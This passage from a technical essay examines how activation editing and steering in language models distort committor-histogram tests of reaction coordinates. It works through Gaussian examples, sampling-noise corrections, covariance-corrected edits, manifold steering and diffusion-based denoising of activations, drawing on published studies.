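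Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sets of yes/no questions about personas. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answers more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. The fit covers a limited range of strengths, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that very strong steering pushes activations out of the region where the belief is defined. In some other models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

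Mishra and colleagues reply that the two methods cannot be equivalent inside the model. A steered activation generally has no matching prompt, so there may be no series of examples that reproduces the same internal trajectory, and in their experiments adding examples did not bring natural activations closer to steered ones. This is a good objection to treating the activations as identical, but it does not refute the claim about behaviour, because two different activations can give the same answer with the same probability. Their experiments also used smaller models and measured the total distance between activations, whereas the belief theory concerns only the projection on the steering vector.

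For a committor test, the belief theory's bigger weakness is that its evidence consists of averages. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's mean response over many contexts, and note that it fits averages better than it fits the raw data. As with a calibrated probe, the averages could be right even if natural states with even odds all had committors near 0.5 and edited ones had committors near either 0 or 1. The experiments also measured only the probability of an immediate "yes" or "no". When several hundred tokens of reasoning follow a single edit, the earlier text has many more opportunities to affect the answer.

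## How the choice of states changes the committor histogram

Editing can distort a committor histogram even if the model handles every edited activation normally. Adding a committor to the earlier example of two correlated coordinates shows how.

### A two-variable example

Call the score in that example $x$ and the second coordinate $y$, and suppose that they make up the whole activation. As before, they are jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The candidate coordinate is $x$, but the committor depends on $y$:

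$$p_B = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2y}}$$

We can think of $y$ as the result of the model's calculation so far and $x$ as a probe score that tracks it closely. The log-odds of "yes", $\ln[p_B/(1-p_B)]$, are $2y$. The experimenter tests the isosurface $x = 0$.

Among harvested states with $x = 0$, $y$ has mean 0 and variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so its standard deviation is 0.44. The histogram of these states' committors has a single peak at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19. About two thirds of the committors are between 0.3 and 0.7.

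If the experimenter instead takes base states from the whole natural distribution, sets $x$ to 0 and leaves $y$ unchanged, the standard deviation of $y$ stays at 1. About 27% of the edited states have committors below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 1% of the harvested ones. The histogram has two peaks, near 0.02 and 0.98, and its standard deviation is 0.31, higher than the 0.29 of a flat histogram.

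*What Rate Theories Compute* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a broad distribution at the proposed transition surface means the coordinate omits information needed to predict the outcome. This rule assumes that the states come from the natural distribution on the isosurface, and the histogram for those states has one peak. An experimenter who applied the rule to the edited states would reject $x$, even though both tests use the same coordinate, model and value of $x$.

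In this example, $x$ has no influence of its own on the committor, so the edit leaves the committor unchanged. Both histograms would be the same even if $x$ did have an influence, because any multiple of $x$ added to the log-odds is zero at $x = 0$. Suppose the log-odds are $3x + 2y$, and a base state has $x = -1$ and $y = -0.9$. Setting $x$ to 0 raises its committor from 0.008 to 0.14. This is still below the 0.5 of a typical natural state at $x = 0$, because the edited state's $y$ keeps the value that usually accompanies $x = -1$.

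The edited histogram also contains no information about how well $x$ predicts the committor. Harvested states would have a committor spread of 0.07 if the correlation were 0.99, and 0.31 if it were 0. The edited states have a spread of 0.31 in both cases, so the test cannot distinguish an excellent coordinate from a useless one.

### When one peak becomes two

The point at which a single peak splits has a simple formula. Let $z$ be the log-odds, and suppose $z$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The density of the committor $p$ is then

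$$f(p) = \frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-z^2/2s^2}\; \frac{1}{p(1-p)}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The last factor appears because equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in probability. Going from $z = 0$ to $z = 1$ raises the committor from 0.50 to 0.73, but going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98. States with quite different log-odds therefore collect in the end bins of the histogram.

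Taking the logarithm of $f$ and differentiating with respect to $z$ gives

$$\frac{d \ln f}{dz} = \tanh\frac{z}{2} - \frac{z}{s^2}$$

This is zero at $z = 0$, where the committor is 0.5. Close to that point $\tanh(z/2)$ is approximately $z/2$, so the derivative is approximately

$$z\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{s^2}\right)$$

If $s^2$ is less than 2, the density has only one peak, at the centre, because $\tanh(z/2)$ is smaller than $z/2$ for positive $z$. If $s^2$ is greater than 2, the centre is a dip between two peaks.

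In the example, the log-odds variance is $4 \times 0.19 = 0.76$ for harvested states and 4 for edited states. The histogram for edited states has two peaks, at $z = \pm 3.83$, where $\tanh(z/2) = z/4$. The density at each peak is about twice the density at a committor of 0.5. When the histogram begins to split, the committor spread is 0.26, slightly less than that of a flat histogram.

How strongly the committor depends on $y$ determines whether the edit changes the number of peaks. If the log-odds are $cy$ instead of $2y$, their variance is $0.19c^2$ for harvested states and $c^2$ for edited ones. For $c$ between 1.41 and 3.24, harvesting gives one peak and editing gives two. Both give one peak below that range and two above it, although the edited histogram is always wider.

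Requiring the committor histogram to have a single peak is a lenient standard. In *p(TP|q) peak maximization*, Peters (2010) models the committors on an isosurface with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. He suggests that a transition surface should have a standard deviation below 0.15, because the curve begins to look like a peak at about that width. The coordinate $x$ has a standard deviation of 0.19 and would need a correlation of nearly 0.95 to meet this standard. Peters derives standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.12 from published simulations of two folding proteins, so $x$ would be an ordinary, imperfect coordinate by the standards of chemistry, though editing makes it look far worse.

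### Base states that shift or narrow the histogram

The widening comes from pooling many shifted histograms. Among natural states with $x = x_0$, the values of $y$ are centred on $0.9x_0$ with a variance of 0.19, and setting $x$ to 0 does not change them. If the base states all had $x = -1.11$, their $y$ values would be centred on $-1$, and the edited states would have a median committor of 0.12 and a spread of 0.11. An experimenter could easily produce this histogram by taking every base state from runs that leaned towards "no", a natural choice when trying to push a model towards "yes".

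An off-centre peak usually suggests that the isosurface is in the wrong place. In *Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps*, Evans, Cameron and Tiwary (2022) used two methods to predict where the committor equals 0.5 for a cluster of seven particles that rearranges from a trapezoid into a hexagon. They then sampled 1,000 points on each predicted surface and started 200 trajectories from each point. The histogram peaked at 0.5 for one surface and at 0.75 for the other, so the second method had misplaced the transition. With edited states, an off-centre peak could also come from the editing. In the two-variable example, the isosurface $x = 0$ is in the right place, and the peak is off-centre only because $y$ did not move with $x$. Raising the target value of $x$ in response would move the surface away from the right place and leave the error in $y$ uncorrected.

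When the base states have a range of $x$ values, each value contributes its own shift, and the variance of $y$ becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = 0.19 + 0.81\,\mathrm{Var}(x_{\text{base}})$$

Base states from the whole natural distribution have $\mathrm{Var}(x_{\text{base}}) = 1$, which restores the full variance of 1. The histogram keeps a single peak only if $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ stays below 0.5. Base values that are normally distributed around 0 satisfy this if their standard deviation is below 0.62. Editing therefore distorts the histogram less when the base states are already near the isosurface, but if such states were plentiful, the experimenter could harvest them and would have little reason to edit.

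A narrow choice of base states causes the opposite error. Suppose they all come from one family of prompts, perhaps a single puzzle with different names, and $y$ varies among them with a standard deviation of 0.2 around 0. After the edit, the committor spread is 0.10, so the coordinate passes Peters's standard, which it narrowly fails on harvested states with $x = 0$. The histogram is narrow because $y$, the omitted variable, hardly varies among the base states, so it would look the same even if $x$ and $y$ were uncorrelated and $x$ predicted nothing.

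The two errors can also combine. If the same prompt family had $y$ centred on $-1$, the edited states would form a sharp peak at 0.12 with a spread of about 0.04, which looks like the histogram of an excellent coordinate with a misplaced midpoint.

Chemists sometimes construct states too, which carries a similar risk. In *Crystal Nucleation Kinetics and Mechanism*, Minh, Hall and colleagues (2025) cut spherical seeds from a perfect crystal and inserted them into a simulated liquid, removing the liquid particles that overlapped with them. They let the surroundings settle, then started eight trajectories from each seed at several temperatures. They treated a seed as critical, meaning about equally likely to grow or melt, at the temperature where it grew in three to five of the eight trajectories. This may be adequate for their purpose, which was to estimate the energy of the crystal's surface.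 In a histogram test, however, seeds that began as perfect spheres would probably vary less in shape and internal order than crystals that form by themselves. If the candidate coordinate were crystal size, the histogram could be narrow for that reason alone.

The choice of states can change how good a coordinate appears, even without any editing. *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* studies a reaction in which a chloride ion replaces the chlorine atom in methyl chloride. The researchers first ranked coordinates by how well they predicted the outcomes of trajectories started during transition path sampling. Adding a variable for the carbon atom's position relative to its three hydrogens improved the best two-variable coordinate by about 4.5 times the minimum gain they required for an extra parameter. But adding it did not help in the committor histogram test.

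The two rankings probably disagree because they used different states. Transition path sampling concentrates on states near the barrier, where the new variable is informative. Far from the barrier, thermal motion can bring this variable close to its transition value while the committor is still near 0 or 1. The isosurface of the combined coordinate included many such states.

No simple rule for choosing base states removes these errors. Drawing them from the whole natural distribution causes the largest widening in the example, even though it seems the most neutral choice. Drawing them from a single family of prompts avoids the widening but can hide the omitted variable. The edited states need the same distribution of $y$ as natural states with $x = 0$, and an edit that changes only $x$ achieves this only if the base states already have that distribution.

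### Errors outside the two-variable model

In the two-variable example, the committor is the same function of $x$ and $y$ for edited and natural states. In a language model, an edit may change how the model behaves, which can also produce similar histograms. The calculations in this subsection are illustrations.

An edit may be so strong that it alone determines the outcome. The risk is especially high with the very long edits along steering vectors almost perpendicular to the probe direction. Suppose such an edit adds 6 to the log-odds of every edited state in the example. About 97% of the states would then have committors above 0.9, whatever their $y$. The strength of the edit, rather than the quality of the coordinate, would give the histogram a narrow peak near 1.

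An edit that damages the model could even produce the ideal result, a single sharp peak at 0.5. If the edit left the model unable to use its earlier reasoning, so that it guessed "yes" half the time on every question, every committor would be 0.5. This is only a possibility, but it means that a narrow peak at 0.5 needs as much scrutiny as two peaks do.

A hidden pathway could instead affect only some of the states. If it gave 20% of otherwise natural states a committor of 0.98, the histogram would gain a small second cluster and its spread would rise from 0.19 to about 0.26.

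The unedited text may also return the model to its starting behaviour. If it does, each edited state keeps roughly the committor of its base state, and the shape of the histogram depends entirely on where the base states came from. In the earlier example with two humps at $-3$ and $+3$, base states from both humps would give sharp peaks near 0 and 1, while base states from the "no" hump alone would give a single peak near 0. The first histogram would look like the result of a very bad coordinate and the second like the result of a badly misplaced isosurface, but neither would test the coordinate.

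Runs that never reach an answer make the committor harder to estimate. *All Paths All at Once* (2026) reports a test on alanine dipeptide in which 14 to 20 of 20 probe trajectories failed to reach either end state within the allotted time. Leaving out such trajectories gives a true committor estimate only under assumptions about how they would have ended. For a language model, suppose that 20 continuations from one state give nine "yes" answers, three "no" answers and eight texts that reach the length limit. Leaving out the eight gives an estimate of 0.75, but the fraction of "yes" answers among all 20 could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85, depending on how the eight would have ended. If edited states produce unfinished texts more often than harvested ones, leaving those texts out will distort the two histograms by different amounts.

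The continuations must also follow the same rules in both tests. Otherwise, the experimenter might attribute a difference to the edit when the sampling temperature or the length limit caused it.

### Separating true spread from sampling noise

All the committor spreads in the example are for exact committors. A real histogram is wider, because each committor is an estimate from $N$ continuations. For a state with committor $p$, the estimate has a variance of $p(1-p)/N$. If the true committors have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $p(1-p)$ over all states is $\mu(1-\mu) - \sigma^2$. Adding the variance of the true committors gives the formula that the discussion of harvesting used without proof:

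$$\sigma_H^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{\mu(1-\mu) - \sigma^2}{N} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N}$$

With $N = 20$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the last term is 0.0125, so even a perfect coordinate gives a histogram with a standard deviation of 0.11. The table applies the formula to the two-variable example.

| States at $x = 0$ | Mean and standard deviation of $y$ | Shape of the true distribution | True spread | Width of histogram with $N = 20$ |
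|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested | 0 and 0.44 | One peak at 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Edited, base states from the whole natural distribution | 0 and 1 | Peaks near 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Edited, base states from one narrow prompt family | 0 and 0.2 | One narrow peak at 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Edited, base states at $x = -1.11$ | $-1$ and 0.44 | One lopsided peak, median 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

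Noise makes the cases look more alike. The true spread of the harvested states is almost twice that of the states from the narrow prompt family, but with 20 continuations per state the histogram is only about 1.5 times as wide. Peters solves the formula for the true variance, so that the experimenter can remove the noise:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{N\sigma_H^2 - \mu_H(1-\mu_H)}{N-1}$$

Here $\mu_H$, the mean of the histogram, estimates $\mu$ directly. For the harvested states, $\sigma_H^2$ is 0.0461, and the formula gives $(0.922 - 0.25)/19 = 0.0354$, or a spread of 0.19. *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* subtracts $\mu_H(1-\mu_H)/N$ from $\sigma_H^2$ but omits the factor $1 - 1/N$. This underestimates the true spread by about 2.5% with 20 runs per state and by 11% with five.

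The corrected variance can be negative, which means the histogram is no wider than the expected noise. For a perfect coordinate, this should happen in about half of all tests. A small test also can't rule out a modest spread. With 100 states and 20 runs from each, the histogram's variance has a standard error of roughly 14%, so a true spread of 0.06 is hard to distinguish from none. Neither calculation can correct for badly chosen states. The correction would accurately recover the edited states' value of 0.31, which would still be wrong for the natural distribution.

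Estimates of individual committors are unreliable when each state gets very few runs. In the seeding procedure of Minh and colleagues, a seed with a true committor of 0.5 would have three to five successes in eight runs 71% of the time, but a seed with a true committor of 0.3 would also fall in that range 44% of the time. An experimenter who kept only the states that passed such a filter could therefore still have states that favor one outcome mixed in with the undecided ones.

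If the aim is only to estimate the overall spread, however, many states with few runs each are better than a few states with many runs. According to Peters, the mean and spread usually need less than a tenth of the trajectories in a traditional test. Suppose an experimenter can afford 2,000 continuations for the harvested states in the example. Dividing them among 20 states, with 100 each, gives the true spread with a standard error of about 17%. Using 200 states with ten continuations each reduces the error to about 9%. (Both figures treat the histogram as roughly normal.)

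This calculation assumes that obtaining a state takes no compute, which is nearly true of edited states. But in the earlier two-hump example, each harvested state took about 167,000 tokens to find, whereas 100 continuations of 400 tokens take 40,000, so running 100 continuations per harvested state would be sensible. More continuations also help to show the histogram's shape, which matters because the mean and variance alone don't reveal whether there are two peaks. With ten continuations per state, the estimates can take only 11 values.

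Published molecular tests vary widely in size. Peters and Trout (2006), in *Obtaining reaction coordinates by likelihood maximization*, used 32,000 trajectories to produce a histogram for clusters in the Ising model, a grid of cells that can each be in one of two states. *Free energies and optimal reaction coordinates via entropy production* (2026) used 300 configurations of two fullerene molecules in a solvent, spread evenly along the distance between the molecules instead of lying on one isosurface, and measured how far the committors deviated from a fitted sigmoid curve. The SN2 histogram for the original coordinate, the difference between the two carbon–chlorine distances, contained 170 configurations within 0.01 ångströms of the target value and was rather flat.

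| Test | States | Runs per state | Total runs | Noise at a committor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* | 100 at each of three concentrations | 20 | 6,000 | 0.11 |
| *Free energies and optimal reaction coordinates via entropy production* | 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 0.05 |
| Evans and colleagues | 1,000 on each of two surfaces | 200 | 400,000 | 0.04 |

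If a language model writes 400 tokens per continuation, one histogram as large as the salt test's would take 800,000 tokens, and one as large as the particle-cluster test's would take 80 million. The smaller size is enough to detect the difference between the harvested and edited states in the example, whose histograms would have widths of 0.21 and 0.33. Larger tests help detect small clusters of unusual states.

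### Possible causes of each histogram shape

The same histogram shape can result from the coordinate, the choice of states or the edit. The table lists the main possibilities for a test at a value where the experimenter expects a committor of 1/2.

| Histogram | If the states are representative | If the states or edits are at fault |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow peak at 0.5 | The coordinate captures what determines the committor there | Base states too alike; states selected from runs that switched; a damaged model that guesses |
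| One narrow peak elsewhere between 0 and 1 | The isosurface with even odds is at another value | Base states that all lean the same way |
| One narrow peak near 0 or 1 | The isosurface lies well inside one outcome's region | An edit that fixes the outcome; context that restores the starting behaviour when all base states come from one side |
| Broad or flat | The coordinate omits a variable with a gradual effect | An omitted variable that keeps the spread it had in the base states; a band that is too wide; too few runs per state |
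| Two peaks near 0 and 1 | The coordinate omits a variable that has mostly settled the outcome | An omitted variable that keeps the spread it had in the base states; context that restores the starting behaviour when base states come from both sides |
| A main peak with a small cluster near 0 or 1 | The coordinate fails for one group of texts | A hidden pathway that affects some states; several states taken from one run |

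## Edits designed to keep states close to natural ones

In the two-variable example, the plain edit spoiled the histogram because the experimenter changed $x$ without changing $y$. The remedy is to change $y$ too, by as much as it usually changes with $x$. A formula from geostatistics does this for every number in an activation at once, and it gives exactly the right set of states if activations are normally distributed. For activations that are not, researchers have fitted curves through natural activations and trained generative models that pull an edited activation back towards natural ones. They built these tools for steering, where each edited activation only has to look natural. For a histogram, the edited activations must also vary among themselves as natural ones do, and some of these tools remove that variation.

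### Moving the rest of the activation with the score

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of natural activations, which records how each pair of numbers in an activation varies together. The covariance-corrected edit is

$$h' = h + \frac{c - w \cdot h}{w \cdot \Sigma w}\,\Sigma w$$

Taking the dot product with $w$ gives $w \cdot h' = c$, so the edit reaches the isosurface. It differs from the shortest edit only in moving along $\Sigma w$ instead of $w$. Each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between one number in the activation and the score, and $w \cdot \Sigma w$ is the variance of the score. Their ratio is the slope from an ordinary regression of that number on the score, so the edit changes each number by the amount the regression predicts.

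The proof that this gives the right distribution is short. Write $s = w \cdot h$ for the score and $g = \Sigma w / (w \cdot \Sigma w)$ for the vector of slopes, and split the activation into two parts:

$$h = g s + r, \qquad r = h - g s$$

The covariance between the remainder $r$ and the score $s$ is $\Sigma w - g\,(w \cdot \Sigma w) = 0$. If activations are normally distributed, $r$ and $s$ are jointly normal, so zero covariance makes them independent. Fixing the score at $c$ therefore leaves the distribution of $r$ unchanged, and natural activations with that score are distributed as $gc + r$. The edited activation is $h + g(c - s)$, which is also $gc + r$.

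In *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes*, Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020) call this result Matheron's update rule and trace its use to geostatistics in the early 1970s. In *The Ensemble Kalman Update is an Empirical Matheron Update*, MacKinlay (2025) shows that the ensemble Kalman filter, which corrects simulations with new observations, uses the same update with covariances estimated from samples.

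In the two-variable example, $w = (1, 0)$ and $\Sigma w = (1, 0.9)$, so the edit to $x = 0$ turns $(x, y)$ into $(0,\; y - 0.9x)$. The variance of $y - 0.9x$ is $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44, the same as for harvested states. The edit moves a base state at $(-2, -1.5)$ to $(0, 0.3)$. Its $y$ stays 0.3 above the typical value, which is $-1.8$ at $x = -2$ and 0 at $x = 0$. Its committor rises from 0.05 to 0.65, whereas the plain edit would leave it at 0.05.

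The correction also makes the result less sensitive to the choice of base states. Because $r$ is independent of the score, base states chosen by score alone give the same histogram, whatever their score. The base states at $x = -1.11$, which produced a misplaced peak at 0.12 under the plain edit, now produce the correct histogram. Choosing base states by anything related to $r$ still distorts the histogram, so drawing them all from a single family of prompts can again make it too narrow.

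For an activation with 4,000 numbers, the edit uses only 4,000 slopes, not the roughly 8 million distinct entries of the covariance matrix, but small errors in the slopes still add up. If the edit moves the score by $k$ standard deviations, and the experimenter estimated the slopes of $d$ numbers from $n$ independent activations, the total error is roughly $k\sqrt{d/n}$, in units of natural standard deviations. For $k = 3$ and $d = 4{,}000$, this is 6 with 1,000 activations and 0.6 with 100,000. The error pushes all the edited states in the same wrong direction, so averaging over them does not reduce it.

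MacKinlay describes a common remedy for small samples, adding a constant to the estimated covariances so that they can be inverted. This would do harm here because the edit only has to invert the variance of the score. If 0.1 were added to a variance of 1, the edit would cover only 91% of the distance to $q^*$.

### Two classes and a discriminant probe

Activations from runs that end in "yes" and "no" may form two clusters, which together are not normally distributed. Suppose that each cluster is normal, that both have the same covariance $S$, and that their means differ by $\Delta = \mu_B - \mu_A$. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to build a probe for such data, uses the weights

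$$w = S^{-1}\Delta$$

and logistic regression finds the same direction if it has enough data. Multiplying both sides by $S$ gives $Sw = \Delta$. The covariance-corrected edit therefore moves along the difference between the class means, which is the usual steering vector:

$$h' = h + \frac{c - w \cdot h}{w \cdot \Delta}\,\Delta$$

Using the covariance of all activations pooled together gives the same edit. If a share $p$ of the activations is in class B, the pooled covariance is $S + p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$, and the extra term only adds another multiple of $\Delta$ to $\Sigma w$.

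This is an argument for editing along the mean difference, even though a shorter edit would give the same score. If the assumptions above hold, the mean-difference edit also changes the activation in other directions exactly as natural activations change when their score does.

The edit is also exact in this case, although the pooled activations are not normal. The earlier proof applies within each cluster. The remainder $r$ has the same mean in both clusters, because the clusters differ only along $\Delta$ and the split assigns all of that difference to the score. So $r$ is independent of the score and of the class. In the example with humps at $-3$ and $+3$, base states from either hump would give the same, correct set of states at $q = 0$.

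An experimenter can test the main assumption by fitting the regression slopes separately in each class. If the two sets of slopes clearly differ, or point away from the mean difference, no single direction is right for all base states.

### Curved and clustered activations

With three clusters, the edit can fail badly. For example, suppose 45% of states are "no" states centred at $(-3, 0)$, 45% are "yes" states centred at $(3, 0)$, and 10% are undecided states centred at $(0, 4)$. All three clusters have unit variance, and the first number is the score. About nine in ten natural states with a score of 0 are then in the undecided cluster. The layout is symmetrical, so the covariance between the two numbers is zero and the correction does nothing. The edit therefore moves a typical "no" state to $(0, 0)$, four standard deviations from the centre of the undecided cluster. Activations that lie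 along a curve cause the same problem, because a straight regression line doesn't follow the curve.

Wilson and colleagues prove a more general lemma that suggests a repair. Suppose that $h = f(s) + r$, where $f$ can be any function of the score and $r$ is independent of the score. Natural activations with score $c$ are then distributed as $f(c) + r$, so the edit

$$h' = h + f(c) - f(s)$$

is exact. Here $f(s)$ is the average natural activation at score $s$, which the experimenter could estimate by averaging activations in narrow bands of the score. In the three-cluster example, $f$ bends upwards in the middle, and the edit moves the typical "no" state to about $(0, 3.6)$, close to the undecided cluster.

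The repair works only if the scatter around the curve is the same at every score, and a committor test can give the wrong result when it isn't. Suppose that decided states have a second number near 0, while undecided ones split into two groups at $+2$ and $-2$. If the committor depends on that number as it did on $y$, the two groups have committors near 0.98 and 0.02, and harvested states give two peaks. But the average at a score of 0 lies between the groups, so edited states made from decided ones would gather there and give a single peak at 0.5. The coordinate would pass the test because the edit had removed the variable that the coordinate omits.

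The lengths of real activations give a mild example of curvature. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, found that the lengths of last-token activations in four models had a standard deviation of only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. Activations at a given layer therefore lie close to a sphere, which any straight edit eventually leaves. This hardly matters for a short edit: with unit variances, moving three standard deviations at right angles to an activation of length 63 lengthens it by 0.1%. A right-angle edit a third as long as the activation lengthens it by 5%, which is comparable to the natural variation, and longer edits soon exceed that variation.

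Dalili and colleagues restore the activation's original length after steering. A histogram test would need the edit described earlier that preserves this length while setting the coordinate to $c$.

### Curves through averaged activations

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, from May 2026, is the most detailed work on curved edits. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the last-token activation at layer 28 and kept only its components along the 64 directions in which the activations varied most. They then averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

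To steer from one answer to another, they took 50 points along the curve and inserted each into the model on 16 prompts. For comparison, they did the same along the straight line between the two averages. Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight line, the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated tokens than to any single day.

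They measured how natural the outputs were with an energy. First they fitted a second curve, $\mathcal{M}_y$, through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. The energy of a path adds up the distance from each output $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on that curve, using

$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The curved path had an energy of 0.34 for weekdays, compared with 0.93 for the straight one. The figures were 0.36 and 1.09 for months, 2.42 and 6.95 for letters, and 5.21 and 13.49 for ages.

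However, the two methods differed in more than the shape of their paths. The curved method replaced only the 64 main components and kept the rest of each prompt's own activation. The straight method replaced the entire activation with a point between two averages, which erased everything else the activation encoded about the prompt. When *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the same model and confined both paths to the 64 components, most of the difference disappeared.

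| Path in the test by Oozeer and colleagues | Part replaced | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 64 components | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Spline | 64 components | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Learned geometry | Whole activation | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

This result is also inconclusive, because on some tasks neither path changed the model's output much. On the weekday task, a day was the most likely next token at only 4% to 5% of the points on either path, and the target day ranked first at the end of 29% of paths. I conclude from these two studies only that the original energies overstate the benefit of curvature, not that curvature is unimportant.

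The third row of the table shows the method that Oozeer and colleagues proposed. They trained a small network to place activations close together when those activations lead to similar output probabilities, then looked for the shortest path as measured by that network. The method needs no labelled averages. It gave the lowest energies on the two tasks with few possible answers and the highest on the other two. It also replaced the whole activation, so it differs from the other two rows in the same way that the original comparison did.

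Using output probabilities to position states would make a committor test nearly circular. If an experimenter adjusted activations until "yes" and "no" were equally likely, the test's histogram would peak at 0.5 even if the coordinate were a poor one.

In the spline work on Llama 3.1 70B, adding larger numbers of days made the weekday questions harder and left the model less certain. The average activations for each range of numbers formed a separate ring, and the rings together formed a shape like a curved cylinder. Uncertainty may therefore have its own direction in activation space. If so, a point halfway between two confident answers need not resemble a state in which the model is unsure.

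These paths run through averages, which is the bigger obstacle to using them for a histogram. All states edited to one point on the curve receive the same 64 main components, whatever their base states were. In the two-variable example, replacing the activation with the natural average at $x = 0$ gives every state $y = 0$ and a committor of exactly 0.5, regardless of how good the coordinate is. An experimenter could avoid this by using the fitted curve as $f$ in the edit above, so that each state moves by the difference between two points on the curve and keeps its own offset from it. If the spline was fitted by answer, the experimenter would first have to refit it by score.

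### Adding noise to an edited activation and removing it

A generative model can learn the distribution of natural activations without assuming that it has a particular shape. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, to generate activations instead. They call the result a Generative Latent Prior. They trained on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web text. Their models had 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters for a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and 3.4 billion for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one graphics processor.

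In training, they mixed each natural activation $z_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

and taught the network to predict $\varepsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following the predictions backwards from pure noise at $t = 1$ to $t = 0$ generates a new activation.

Repairing an edited activation uses only part of this route. The experimenter adds the steering vector, rescales each number by its natural mean and standard deviation, and then mixes in noise. Luo and colleagues used $t = 0.5$, an equal mix of activation and noise. The network removes the noise in 20 steps, and a last step restores the original scale. With more noise, the network can correct the activation more, but less of the edit survives.

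They checked the generated activations using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. For the smaller Llama, the distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones was 0.53 with the largest network. The distance was 0.22 between two sets of real activations and 1.99 between a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and the originals. For the larger Llama, the corresponding distances were 5.93, 2.60 and 6.91. A small Fréchet distance doesn't establish that a model will process the generated activations normally, because Finlayson and colleagues found that models process random vectors abnormally even when their means and covariances match those of natural activations.

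Luo and colleagues' behavioural check is more convincing. They added noise to ordinary activations throughout a text, removed it, and put the results back into the larger Llama. This raised the model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder's reconstructions.

In steering tests on sentiment, personas and 500 autoencoder directions, denoising gave a stronger effect at the same fluency. For one persona, the steering coefficient could be 3 with denoising but only 2 without it at the same fluency score, a low 34 out of 100. Denoising helped most when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation. An edit that moves a probe score by a few standard deviations is usually far shorter, so these gains may not carry over to a histogram test.

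Denoising also changes the score that the experimenter has just set. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for normally distributed activations and a perfect denoiser. Noising to $t = 0.5$ and denoising then amounts to

$$h' = \Sigma^{1/2}(\Sigma + I)^{-1/2}(h + \varepsilon)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise. In the two-variable example, denoising after the plain edit gives $x$ a standard deviation of 0.66, so most states have left the isosurface, while that of $y$ falls only from 1 to 0.83.

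The experimenter could set $x$ back to 0 and denoise again, as often as necessary. At this noise level, the standard deviation of $y$ settles at 0.73 and never reaches the correct 0.44. With $t = 0.1$ it does settle at 0.44, after about 100 rounds. Small amounts of noise work because each round is then a small random step with a pull towards denser regions, and resetting the score keeps the walk on the isosurface. This is much like a molecular simulation with a fixed coordinate, and it can likewise get stuck on one side of a barrier. (The reset should be the shortest edit in the denoiser's rescaled units, because that is where the noise is equal in all directions.)

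| Way of obtaining states at $x = 0$ in the two-variable example | Standard deviation of $y$ | Committor spread |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Plain edit | 1 | 0.31 |
| Covariance-corrected edit | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Replacement with the natural average | 0 | 0 |
| Plain edit and denoising from $t = 0.5$, repeated | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Plain edit and denoising from $t = 0.1$, repeated | 0.44 | 0.19 |

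The corrected edit does as well as 100 rounds of denoising here only because the example is normally distributed. A good denoiser trained on the right activations should do better when their distribution is curved or split. Luo and colleagues trained theirs on web text, so it pulls activations towards those of ordinary web pages. Their denoiser also processes each token's activation separately, without information about the preceding text, so it could turn an edited activation from one arithmetic problem into one that looks natural for a different problem. The yes/no test would need a denoiser trained on activations from the chosen questions and token positions.

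### Generating activations for a chosen condition

A model that generated activations with a requested score would make the repeated corrections unnecessary. The closest published method seems to be *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026). *UniSteer* also trains a network to turn noise into activations, but gives it a written description of the desired behaviour, such as "Be helpful", along with the layer and the token position. The training data came from about 270,000 labelled examples, and each of three small chat models had its own network.

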